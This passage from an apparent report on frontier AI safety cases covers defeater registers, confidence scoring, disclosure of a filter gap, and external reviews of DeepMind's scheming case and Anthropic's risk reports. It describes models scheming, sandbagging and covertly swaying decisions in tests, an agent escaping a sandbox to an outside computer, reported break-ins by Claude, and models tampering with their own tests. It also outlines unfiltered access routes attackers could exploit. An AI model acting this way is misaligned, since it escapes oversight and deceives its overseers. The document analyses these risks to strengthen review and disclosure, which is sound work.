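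The same problem affects attempts to express this kind of confidence as a number. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means that the team has identified ten doubts and resolved eight. It is not a fraction and has little to do with the probability that the claim is true. The notation also doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds, and a team can get a better result by looking less hard for doubts. A team that identified three doubts and resolved them all gets 3|3, or total confidence, while a team that identified 50 and resolved 48 does not.

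*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether resolving a doubt raises confidence or only restores it to what it was before the doubt came up. The answer probably depends on how the doubt was resolved. If the missing requests had turned out to be harmless server checks, the claim would have passed a test it could have failed, and the company could be somewhat more confident in it. If the company finds a real gap, it may be less confident than before even after closing it, as Anthropic was after discovering its unfiltered feedback platforms. A register that marks both outcomes "resolved" doesn't show which one occurred.

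### Defeater Cards

Engineers record defeaters in many different ways, and often badly. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, noticed that several defeaters in the published literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". In June 2026 they proposed a standard form. Each card begins with an identifier, keywords, type, version, date and status (such as open, mitigated or residual), followed by six questions:

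| Question | What the author fills in |
|---|---|
| What? | The claim or evidence affected, a description of the defeater, and how it came to light |
| Why? | The reasons for taking it seriously or dismissing it, the assumptions behind them, and its severity |
| Who? | The people or software that examined it, and their expertise |
| When? | What triggers it, how often, and at what stage of the system's life |
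| Where? | The component and operating conditions it applies to |
| How? | The monitoring or repair, how reliable that is, its limitations, and the risk that remains |

The card has no field for the person who has to fix the problem, or for a deadline. Its "Who?" field is for the people who raised or reviewed the defeater. The omission is surprising in a form for managing defeaters, although an author could put both details in the free comments at the end.

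Gohar and colleagues based the form on 46 papers, from which they derived 16 criteria for good documentation. They present two completed cards, one for a small drone and one for a circuit made of DNA, and have published twelve more covering seven systems. They have not yet tested the cards in a user study. The examples show that the form can be filled in for very different systems, but it is unknown whether using it improves a company's decisions.

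The drone card shows what the form does well. The drone detects other aircraft by combining several sensors, on the assumption that they make up for each other's errors. When the sensors disagree, it can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore", and on two of eight test flights it took evasive action late. The card sets out the faulty assumption, the conditions in which the problem occurs and how often it appeared, so an engineer who joined the project next year could understand it. The proposed repair keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but is "Not available on all airframes". Someone deciding whether to let the drones fly would need to know how many aircraft lack the repair and whether those aircraft may fly in the meantime, but the card includes neither.

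### Ranking doubts in a cyber misuse case

A large case can have dozens of open defeaters, so the team has to decide which to address first. Barrett and colleagues worked out an order using part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The developer in that case can't test for types of attack that nobody has invented, so it promises to detect a new type of attack within one day, revise its safety case within five, and take the system offline within one more. Defeater D1 is that new attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks, and D2 is that managers may resist a shutdown because of its cost.

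The team first tackles any defeater that threatens the logic of the argument. Next come those that would force the widest changes to the system or the case, since they could make other work pointless. It ranks the rest with a score:

score = (probability that the defeater holds + its impact on confidence) / effort to resolve it.

Each part can also have a weight. With equal weights and invented inputs, D1 scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and D2 scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team starts with D1.

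The first two steps are sensible, but the score is flawed because it adds probability to impact. In this example the probabilities are about ten times larger or more, so impact barely affects the score. A trivial defeater with a probability of 0.9, an impact of 0.001 and an effort of 0.1 would score about 9 and rank first. Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in scale and advise teams to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Multiplying probability by impact would be simpler. D1 would still rank first, with 0.10 against 0.02 for D2, but the trivial defeater would score 0.009.

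The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues experimented with a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini given different professional roles. The panel gave seven of the eight defeaters in the wider case a 62 to 73 per cent chance of holding. The results varied little when they repeated the exercise, but this mainly shows that the model gives consistent answers. The panel had done well on 100 general forecasting questions, which is some evidence in its favour, but none of those questions was about whether a particular company's managers would obey a shutdown rule.

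Barrett and colleagues then calculated how confident a reader should be that the developer can react within seven days. They assigned invented probabilities to seven parts of the argument and multiplied them, which gave 17 per cent. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. To reach 95 per cent, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3 per cent (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), and the full safety case has many more parts.

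The method can give a less complete case a higher confidence figure, although a low figure could still be a fair warning about the argument. If the author deleted everything about taking the system offline, the calculated confidence would rise from 17 to 31 per cent, even though the case would be worse. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised both methods, had pointed out that removing part of an argument has this effect, and that the remaining steps would then no longer justify the conclusion. In August 2025 they stopped recommending the methods for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a replacement that takes into account why a claim has several supports. If two different kinds of test support the same claim, for instance, the second can now raise confidence instead of lowering it.

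The impact of some doubts cannot be calculated this way. To accept a residual doubt about whether it can detect new attacks, the developer must estimate the harm from attacks it fails to notice, and nobody knows what those attacks will be. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience in such cases, so that the argument depends on how well people could recover.

When a top-level claim is about a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting the number in the claim and arguing for it directly. This is also good advice for disclosing gaps. If a company writes "We now expect 0.69 successful attempts a year, and our limit is 0.6," readers can see that it has to do something. They would find it hard to act on "Confidence has fallen from 0.25 to 0.17."

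### A model entry for 2 per cent of traffic

The entry below covers the old interface after the company has found the gap but before it has repaired it. All the details are invented. The risk figures come from the earlier example of ten harmful attempts a year and a filter that stops 95 per cent of those it checks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is missing | The filter does not check requests or answers on version 1 of the business interface, which carries 2 per cent of all traffic. |
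| Since when | 3 March 2026, when engineers moved the filter to version 2. An engineer found the gap on 1 December by comparing request counts. |
| Who can reach it | About 6,000 employees of 40 business customers. We checked the identity of each customer but not of its employees. |
| Claims that depend on it | The claim that every exchange passes through the filter is false. The top-level claim has no adequate support until we correct this. The test results for filtered traffic still stand. |
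| Change in estimated risk | From 0.5 successful attempts a year to 0.69 if attackers use all routes evenly, and to 10 if they all use this one. The board's limit is 0.6. |
| Past exposure | Over nine months, about 0.14 extra successes if attackers used all routes evenly, and about 7 in the worst case. Staff will finish searching the stored traffic for misuse by 15 December. |
| Interim measures | Since 2 December, version 1 has given access only to an older model that was too weak to help a novice in our tests. If those tests were right, the risk is back to about 0.5. |
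| Owner | The head of platform engineering, who can close version 1 without asking anyone. |
| Deadline | 22 December 2026. Version 1 will shut down automatically that day unless its traffic goes through the filter. |
| What would reopen the decision | Any sign of misuse in the stored traffic, a successful attempt to get weapons advice from the older model, or another route where the counts don't match. |

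Many companies would write something like this instead: "No safeguard is perfect. Our classifiers may not detect or cover all harmful content in all circumstances, and we are continually working to improve them." This was just as true in February, before the gap existed, and would be true of any other company, so a reader can't tell from it whether anything is wrong. One way to test a limitations paragraph is to ask whether the author could have written it before finding the gap, in which case it doesn't disclose the gap.

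The risk row needs both estimates because nobody knows how many attackers will notice the old interface. The board can see from the row that the company would exceed its limit under either estimate. It therefore could not accept this gap as a residual doubt, and the company had to restrict the old interface immediately.

Barrett and colleagues advise describing risks to executives in negative terms, because people take more risks when the description is positive. In medicine, patients are more willing to accept a drug when they hear that 90 per cent of people have no side effects than when they hear that 10 per cent do. An entry for a filter that covers 98 per cent of traffic should therefore begin with the 2 per cent it doesn't cover, because the 98 per cent figure sounds like a good result.

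Naming an owner and a deadline makes someone responsible for acting on the gap, so the entry does more than admit it exists. The automatic shutdown is useful because it leads to a safe outcome even if nobody acts. Without it, the deadline on the 22nd could pass unnoticed just before the holidays, and the company would have a written record that it knew about the gap and missed its own deadline.

Decision-makers could also state what they do not understand and whether it matters, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes. In this example, the chief executive might write, "I don't know how thoroughly we tested the older model, and the interim measure depends on it." The engineers would then know what to check next.

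### How a long list hides the serious gap

Suppose the company's register has 101 defeaters. The team has resolved 100 of them, mostly spelling mistakes in the test instructions and missing dates on reports. The one still unresolved is the unfiltered interface. A progress chart would show the register as 99 per cent complete, and an executive might reasonably take this as good news.

This can happen without bad intent, because small problems are easier to find and quicker to fix, but it can also be deliberate. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors leave out, misclassify or select defeaters to make a case look more robust than it is. A team can meet a requirement to document its doubts by listing many that don't matter. The length of the Nimrod reports had the same effect.

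A long register can also mislead by treating its entries as unrelated. Suppose a case contains 50 minor doubts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of concealing a serious failure. If they are independent, the chance of at least one such failure is about 5 per cent, which may be too high even though every entry is rated minor. If all 50 depend on the same monitor working, they are one doubt, and the author should rate the monitor. The register therefore needs a combined estimate for each group of similar doubts, as well as a rating for each entry.

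Ordering the entries by their effect on the top-level claim would help most. Any doubt that could change the decision belongs on the first page, and minor entries such as spelling mistakes can go in an appendix. The author's own ranking may be wrong or self-serving, so Gohar and colleagues suggest outside assessment and automatic searches of logs and past failures for defeaters the team left out. A reviewer with little time could also ask the team which entry worries it most, then check where it appears in the document.

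### What disclosure costs

The model entry would help an attacker because it identifies the unprotected route and the 40 companies where a job would give access to it. Suppose the company had published the entry on 1 December, before it restricted the interface, and one attacker in ten had read it and used that route. The expected number of successes would have risen from 0.69 a year to about 1.6, so publishing the entry would have added more expected harm than the gap alone.

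That is a good reason to write two versions. The confidential one contains everything and goes to the board, the regulator and any outside reviewers. The public one can leave out the route and the customers, but should keep the size of the gap, its dates, its effect on the estimated risk, and the deadline. Readers can understand how serious a gap was without knowing how to exploit it. Both versions must reach the same conclusion, since a public report that rated the risk "low" while the confidential one rated it "high" would be a lie. The company should mark each place where it has removed something and give the reason, as California's law generally requires.

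The company can also wait to disclose a gap until it has repaired it. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and Anthropic announced the gap on its feedback platforms about four months after closing it. Waiting works well when somebody is repairing the gap, but a gap that the company has no plan to fix, such as a lack of testing in a language for which it can't find testers, would never be disclosed. A fixed publication date that applies whether or not the repair is finished would prevent that. The company could still ask the regulator for more time if publishing would be dangerous.

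Liability is a harder problem, because the entry gives a plaintiff strong evidence that the company knew about the gap, when it found out and how bad it thought the consequences could be. American courts generally don't allow a later repair as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from fixing things. Companies have asked for similar protection for candid internal criticism, but courts have mostly been reluctant to grant it. The entry also helps the company by showing that it restricted the interface within a day and set a deadline of three weeks, as a careful company would. The legal risk is therefore greatest for a company that writes such an entry and then does nothing.

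Fear of liability or publicity can discourage people from looking for gaps. An engineer whose last discovery led to a lawsuit may not compare the request counts next time. Anthropic's disclosure led to headlines about 133 million unfiltered chats, which a competitor with the same gap would have avoided by not looking for it.

Aviation has dealt with this partly by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report them to NASA, which removes the pilots' names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

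An AI regulator could make a similar offer to companies. It could waive the fine for a gap that a company found itself, reported promptly and repaired on time, while leaving victims free to sue for any harm. The offer would have to exclude gaps that the company had known about for months, or companies would delay reporting until they were about to be caught. The time limit should start when any employee learns of the gap. Otherwise a company could gain time by not telling the people who file the reports.

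## How can a reviewer test whether a case is complete?

A register of defeaters contains only the doubts that the developer's staff had and wrote down. To find what they missed, a reviewer has to repeat part of the search. This is harder if the reviewer starts from the developer's list, because someone who has just read a list of dangers tends to think of variations on them.

In April 2026, the six outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro published their findings and procedure in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The paper is a good guide to how much a small team can find in public documents and where it gets stuck.

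### Why Leveson distrusts safety cases

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues in her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always find a way to argue that something is safe, whether it is or not. She thinks the problem starts with the author's task, because people who set out to prove a system safe will concentrate on the evidence that fits, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An engineer at the chatbot company might put the 990 blocked requests in the summary and describe the other ten as "unusual prompts" in an appendix, without meaning to mislead.

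In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list thread about a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) added that reviewers have the same bias as authors. She also doubted that regulators could find enough people able to judge every kind of argument. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. She opposed certifying systems on the basis of a safety argument, and pointed out that civil aviation has an excellent record under detailed rules.

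Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil after the Piper Alpha disaster, accepts the point about bias in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, but replies that British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for this reason. He adds that detailed rules have a similar weakness, since "follow these rules and you will be safe" also needs evidence. He found no support for Leveson's claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases. But rigorous challenge depends on having people capable of it, so his reply doesn't answer her worry about staffing.

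In the 2014 thread, Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. The Boeing 737 crashes of 2018 and 2019 seem to weaken his assumption that they don't. A congressional inquiry found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator had not passed on important safety information.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) counters that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of the usual objections to them but find the one about confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation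 Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, saying that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

The reviewers of DeepMind's case set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, a remedy they credit to Leveson's 2012 book. A reviewer with this aim reads each claim and asks what would make it false. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to argue for safety as strongly as they can, and that is tolerable only if someone else has the job of arguing that the system is unsafe.

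### A procedure in eight steps

The table applies the procedure to the chatbot with the biological weapons filter.

| Step | What a reviewer might do or find |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scope and the decision | The board is deciding whether to release the model in the app and to businesses, but the case covers only the app. |
| 2. Write down risk pathways before reading the developer's | Each reviewer works alone from a short description of the product, and the team then pools the results. |
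| 3. Compare the two lists | The reviewers thought of contractors who test the model from home. The developer didn't. |
| 4. Trace each vulnerability to a control, its evidence and an owner, then trace back | "Other languages" leads to the filter, a test in forty languages and a named manager. Working backwards, a reviewer finds a filter for voice calls but no vulnerability that mentions voice. |
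| 5. Test the case against past incidents | Anthropic's filter was off for contractors for eleven months. Nothing in this case would have revealed the same gap. |
| 6. Look for defeaters at each step | The company counted requests from the filter's own log, which leaves out whatever bypassed the filter. |
| 7. Build counter-cases | Contractors face no filter, an attacker could become one, and nobody reads their chats, so the company has not shown that the model is safe to release. |
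| 8. Check that every open doubt has an assessed and accepted risk | Four languages remain untested, and nobody has estimated how much risk they add. |

A reviewer should check the scope first. If they can't tell which system or decision the case concerns, they should send it back before spending weeks on the evidence. DeepMind's reviewers considered sending a case back a reasonable option for a team in close contact with the developer. They lacked that contact, so they filled in the missing parts themselves.

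Reviewers usually receive the case on the first day, so they can easily spoil the comparison of pathways by reading it before they list their own. The developer could send a description of the system a week before the case. DeepMind's reviewers recommend forming an independent view first, but all six had read the company's paper before they brainstormed pathways. DeepMind's three threat models (sabotage of code, research and decisions) may therefore have influenced the pathways they listed.

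Tracing controls back to the reasons for them can reveal dangers that somebody noticed but never added to the list. At the chatbot company, the reviewer should find out why somebody built the voice filter. For past incidents, the reviewer can ask which sentence in the case would be false if the same thing happened here. If there is no such sentence, the case probably lacks a claim it needs. Reviewers should choose the incidents before they read the case, so that they don't favour the ones it handles well.

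### Six people, one day a week

The DeepMind review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. The reviewers had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and model testing, although some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before they started, and could comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these first impressions included many of the problems that the team later described in detail, and they made it clear that the case was incomplete. The more experienced reviewers noticed more problems. A few experts could therefore find many of a case's problems in a day, though they would have trouble proving them.

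DeepMind had left "severe harm" undefined and had written in another paper that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers replied that society hasn't agreed on a threshold, so the company has to say what scale of harm it means. They took their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion, from a British government scale and New York's RAISE Act.

The case also lacked a system model, meaning a description of the parts of the system and how they interact. The reviewers built one with eleven components in four layers:

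- the people who assign tasks and those who approve or stop the work;
- the software that runs the agent, assembles its prompts and stores its memory;
- the language model itself;
- the tools, permissions, monitors, logs and incident response.

DeepMind's tests reportedly examined only the language model. An agent's other components could supply abilities that the model lacks. For example, stored memory could let an agent learn about its surroundings over many tasks, which a single-session test would miss. Software that splits a job into small steps could also make a harmful plan look innocent, even if the model is bad at hiding things.

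### Routes to harm without scheming

To test DeepMind's theory that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, the reviewers worked out four pathways:

- A misaligned model weakens the company's defences, and a more capable successor exploits them.
- Staff hand over more and more work to AI until they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to control.
- A misaligned model causes severe harm directly.
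- An employee's mistake gives a model too much access.

Over-reliance and employee error don't require stealth or situational awareness. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that has powerful credentials and an open internet connection, and the agent copies sensitive material and establishes itself on an outside computer. The reviewers called this moderately plausible. About three months later, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by Claude that had begun with much the same mistake.

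This scenario counts against DeepMind's case only if the top-level claim covers it. According to the diagram, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", a claim that includes harm from employee errors, but the text is mostly about harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, expecting human oversight to prevent severe harm of any kind. They recommended that the company narrow the claim or argue for the rest of it. Narrowing the claim is easier, but decision-makers would then need another case for employee errors.

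### Did people ever cause severe harm under ordinary oversight?

DeepMind's argument that a model would need exceptional stealth depends on the premise that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counter-examples and emphasised two.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both errors did this much damage without any stealth because they travelled along a privileged route and the usual checks failed.

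Knight Capital is a weak example, since its loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The damage from the CrowdStrike outage exceeded the threshold, but the outage was an accident. DeepMind could reply that one bad update getting through by luck doesn't show that an employee could cause such damage at will.

The better example appears only in the paper's appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades by Jérôme Kerviel, who had concealed them with fictitious ones. The case suggests that someone can cause severe harm without being among the most skilled deceivers alive, which is close to the level of skill DeepMind's argument requires. It doesn't show that stealth is unnecessary, because Kerviel acted deliberately and had to hide his trades.

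### Three counter-cases

A counter-case combines separate doubts into one argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) uses the term for an assurance case for the opposite of the top-level claim. For the chatbot, that would be an argument that the model is *likely* to help a novice towards a weapon. DeepMind's reviewers made a weaker argument, that the company had not justified its conclusion. This is enough to reject a case, because the developer has to convince the decision-makers, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

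In one counter-case, the reviewers questioned DeepMind's tests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately doing badly.

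The reviewers then asked how much each result should change someone's mind. A model might fail a configuration test because it lacks situational awareness, or because it is aware but gives up easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that models fail 95 per cent of the time without awareness and 80 per cent with it. Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to have or lack awareness should be only 54 per cent confident that it lacks awareness after one failure. The reviewers gave no figures because they thought these would be too subjective. They rated the results as moderate evidence that the model didn't reliably show the tested behaviour, but weak evidence that it lacked the awareness that would matter in real use.

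One objection in this counter-case would defeat any safety case that relied on testing a system from outside, however good the tests were. The reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure rates of around one in a billion, which nobody can do with such tests. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take three billion trials without a failure. The objection may still be correct, but the finding that nine of DeepMind's tests are nearly the same is more useful to DeepMind.

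Another counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind assumed it would oversee AI about as well as it oversees employees, but didn't specify who reviews the work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the system down. AI can act faster than people and produce more than they can read, and many copies of a model may share one weakness. The reviewers also cited one of DeepMind's own stealth tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. DeepMind had used that test in its argument about the model's abilities, but the result undermines the other branch of the case, which relies on people to catch problems. Reviewers can expose conflicts like this one by tracing evidence through the whole case.

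The remaining counter-case is that testing the product isn't enough without evidence about the company that makes it. Developers update their models between major releases, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. A model that writes code inside the company could also tamper with the software that tests it. The reviewers wanted to know who could veto a deployment and what would stop commercial pressure from weakening oversight.

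Feakins and colleagues are wary of a similar idea, that reviewers should read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. They point out that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Their objection seems to apply to a different proposal. Haddon-Cave wanted authors to write their own document with a different attitude, whereas a reviewer writes a counter-case in response to the author.

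Leveson's warning applies to counter-cases too, since anyone can find a way to argue that a system is unsafe. Decision-makers should ask reviewers what evidence would change their minds. DeepMind's reviewers partly answer that question by suggesting repairs for many of the defeaters they list.

### Ten old doubts and ten new ones

The review's appendix lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. For instance, DeepMind had acknowledged that an AI might act too fast for people to oversee, and that DeepMind's own comparison with human test-takers was based on very few people. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing these doubts.

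However, DeepMind didn't estimate the risk from its open defeaters or give a reason for accepting them. It called them important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers concluded that nobody could properly accept the remaining risk on that basis, and they didn't try to estimate confidence in the top-level claim.

Applying the capture-recapture formula to the ten old doubts and ten new ones wouldn't give a valid estimate of how many both sides missed, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's list before they made their own.

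The review could not establish whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe. The reviewers ran no tests of the model and saw no internal documents, so DeepMind may have a hazard log or a system model that they did not see. They judged the case by the standard for deployment decisions. If DeepMind meant it as research, it never set out to provide some of the missing items. The reviewers also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field. They thank Mary Phuong of DeepMind for explaining the top-level claim, but their paper includes no reply from the company to the criticisms.

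### How many flaws do reviewers catch?

In a 2014 reply to Leveson, Andrew Rae of the University of York suggested experiments on which errors reviewers are good or bad at finding. He also wanted to know whether telling reviewers that a system is probably safe makes them worse at reviewing it. In 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins still found little empirical evidence about what safety cases achieve.

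Studies of medical journals give a rough idea of how many flaws reviewers miss. In 1998 Fiona Godlee, an editor at the *British Medical Journal*, and two colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers. The 221 who responded noticed two on average. Sara Schroter and colleagues reported in 2008 that reviewers caught about three of nine major errors, and that training helped only slightly. Journal reviewers are usually volunteers with only a few hours for the task, so a paid team with three months should do better.

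Several reviewers are also more likely to find a flaw than one. If six reviewers work separately and each has a one in four chance of noticing a given flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 82 per cent. The chance is lower for flaws that everybody finds hard to see.

Those experiments used errors that were visible on the page. To test whether reviewers notice omissions, a developer could warn them that it might remove material, then remove ten known vulnerabilities and their controls from the copy it sends them. If the reviewers noticed only three of the ten, their finding nothing else missing would be weak evidence that the case is complete. After the test, the developer would have to give them the full version so that they could finish the review.

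Long safety cases are harder to test for completeness. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much text may comment mainly on its presentation.

Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and prompts, then used four language models to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models' reviews described some real problems, but they sometimes included made-up claims, and some comments were too general to be useful. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, none of which directly measures how many flaws a model missed.

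Those models are well out of date, and current ones would probably be much better at noticing that a claim on page 40 conflicts with a test on page 400. They can also catch omissions when they have the right information, as Claude did with Anthropic's August report. To search for new pathways, a reviewer could give a model the description of the system without the developer's list, just as a human reviewer should start without it.

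### Signs that an outsider can check

Someone with only the published text can still look for signs that a case is incomplete. Each sign is a reason to ask the company about it, and the company may have a good answer.

- The top-level claim is wider than the argument. Compare the wording in the summary or diagram with what the company actually tested.
- The case covers fewer routes to the model than the company offers. Its price list and developer documentation show the public ones, and job adverts for people to chat with its models may reveal others.
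- A word that decides the outcome, such as "severe" or "robust", has no definition.
- There are many tests but few kinds of test. Sort them by what the model has to do, as the reviewers did with DeepMind's eleven.
- A citation doesn't support the claim beside it. DeepMind cited a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues as support for the view that a misaligned model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. The same paper also describes failures of alignment that don't require it.
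- The limitations make no difference to the conclusion. For each one, look for a sentence about how much risk it adds and why the company accepts it.
- Nothing would end the case early. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors to the model within four months, but named no measurable change that would invalidate it sooner.
- A danger from the previous edition has disappeared without explanation.
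- A well-known incident at another company is missing. A case for testing AI agents published after July 2026 should explain why the Hugging Face breach couldn't happen there too.

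## What must reviewers be able to see, and who should they be?

Reviewers need access to a company to find facts about it that are missing from its safety case. They can catch an error by comparing the case with the evidence. If the case gives the number of requests a filter blocked as 990 and the test log records 909, anyone with both documents can find the mistake. An omission leaves no claim to compare. A knowledgeable outsider can sometimes think of a missing danger anyway, but nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that a flag had turned off Anthropic's filters for its contractors.

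Outside testers usually get a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, thinks this is far too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo isn't neutral, because it wants to be one of the evaluators it calls necessary, but the incidents of 2026 support its argument. Someone who had only the finished Claude could have tested it for a year without learning about the flag.

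### What different kinds of access reveal

| Access | What it can reveal | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted text | A gap that the company admits only behind black bars | Anthropic's August 2026 report hid one incident completely |
| Incident logs | Events that contradict a claim in the case | OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in late May |
| System inventory | Models and routes that the case never mentions | Anthropic's feedback platforms had no filter |
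| Staff interviews | Weaknesses that people know about but left out of the case | Two OpenAI employees thought the company wasn't monitoring its tests properly |
| Choice of what to examine | Problems where the company hadn't thought to look | Anthropic found a fourth break-in while gathering records for METR |

An inventory can omit the same things as the safety case. Anthropic didn't think of its feedback platforms as a risk surface, so a list of risk surfaces drawn up for a reviewer would have omitted them too. A reviewer does better with records made for another purpose. For example, the finance department presumably had invoices from the vendors that supplied the contractors. A reviewer who saw those could have asked how 50,000 people got access to the models and why the safety case didn't mention them.

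The right to choose which records to review matters because companies naturally offer their best ones. Suppose a company runs 40 kinds of test, and the monitor is off in one of them. A reviewer who picks ten at random has a 25 per cent chance of including that one. If the company picks the ten, even a manager with no intention of hiding anything would probably choose those with the most complete logs, which are unlikely to include the test without a monitor.

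### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in October 2025, its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and one section of its February 2026 Risk Report in May.

For the pilot, Anthropic let METR read every redacted passage and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also received material that was not in the report, including details about training pressure that probably discouraged Anthropic's models from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning. Such pressure weakens any safeguard that relies on reading the reasoning. The public learned only that there had been some pressure. Anthropic then edited the report in response to METR and to its own Stress-Testing Team, an internal group that challenges the company's safety arguments. The edits mainly clarified the existing situation and did not add new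 safeguards.

The May review was much more critical. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the section's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one in its summary. A reader with only the summary could not have noticed this. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk in any case, because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

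Suppose a company asks 16 of its staff whether a model could do a researcher's job, and 15 say no and one doesn't answer. If the company reports 16 noes, the share of all staff who would say yes could be as high as 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Leaving out the blank raises that limit to 18 per cent, and counting it as a yes raises it to 26 per cent. The sample is so small that even the uncorrected result rules out very little, so METR's complaint about its size is more serious than the miscount. But the miscount suggests that nobody compared the summary with the answers before publication.

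METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. An executive who reads only the last line of such a review will see only the agreement, so a reviewer should give separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the case for it.

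Anthropic planned to correct the public report, and METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one of the version with the expected changes. METR recommends reading the first. Publishing both is good practice, because with only the second review, readers would have lost the evidence that the original needed correcting and known less about how carefully Anthropic checks its work.

METR's scope was also narrow. The same February report rated the risk from biological weapons without considering the unfiltered platforms, but that rating was in a section METR didn't review. A team that checks one section thoroughly can tell the public very little about whether the whole report is complete.

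### Redaction, and a model as reviewer

In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it redacts text that would directly help people misuse its models, and commercial secrets when it thinks the public would gain too little from reading them. Redacting commercial secrets requires Anthropic to weigh its own commercial interest against the public's, so somebody else has to be able to check the result. Anthropic made the removed text available to its Stress-Testing Team and to its technical employees more broadly. It also promised the text to some external reviewers and said it would ask them to comment on the redactions, although Anthropic still makes the final decision.

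Redactions do the most damage when they cover a whole event. If Anthropic had removed only the names and technical details of the incident in its August report, readers could still have learned when it happened, how serious it was and whether it affected the overall rating. Because the report redacts the whole incident, they can't tell whether it would change their minds. A reviewer who has read the passage can partly make up for this with a sentence such as "The missing material would not change our view of the rating."

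Claude, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft, objected to that redaction. A model can read the entire document in minutes at little cost, and the company doesn't have to show secrets to an outsider. But Claude has a severe conflict of interest. Anthropic trained it, and the report is partly about whether models like Claude would secretly undermine their developer. If they would, one would expect Claude to review the report favourably.

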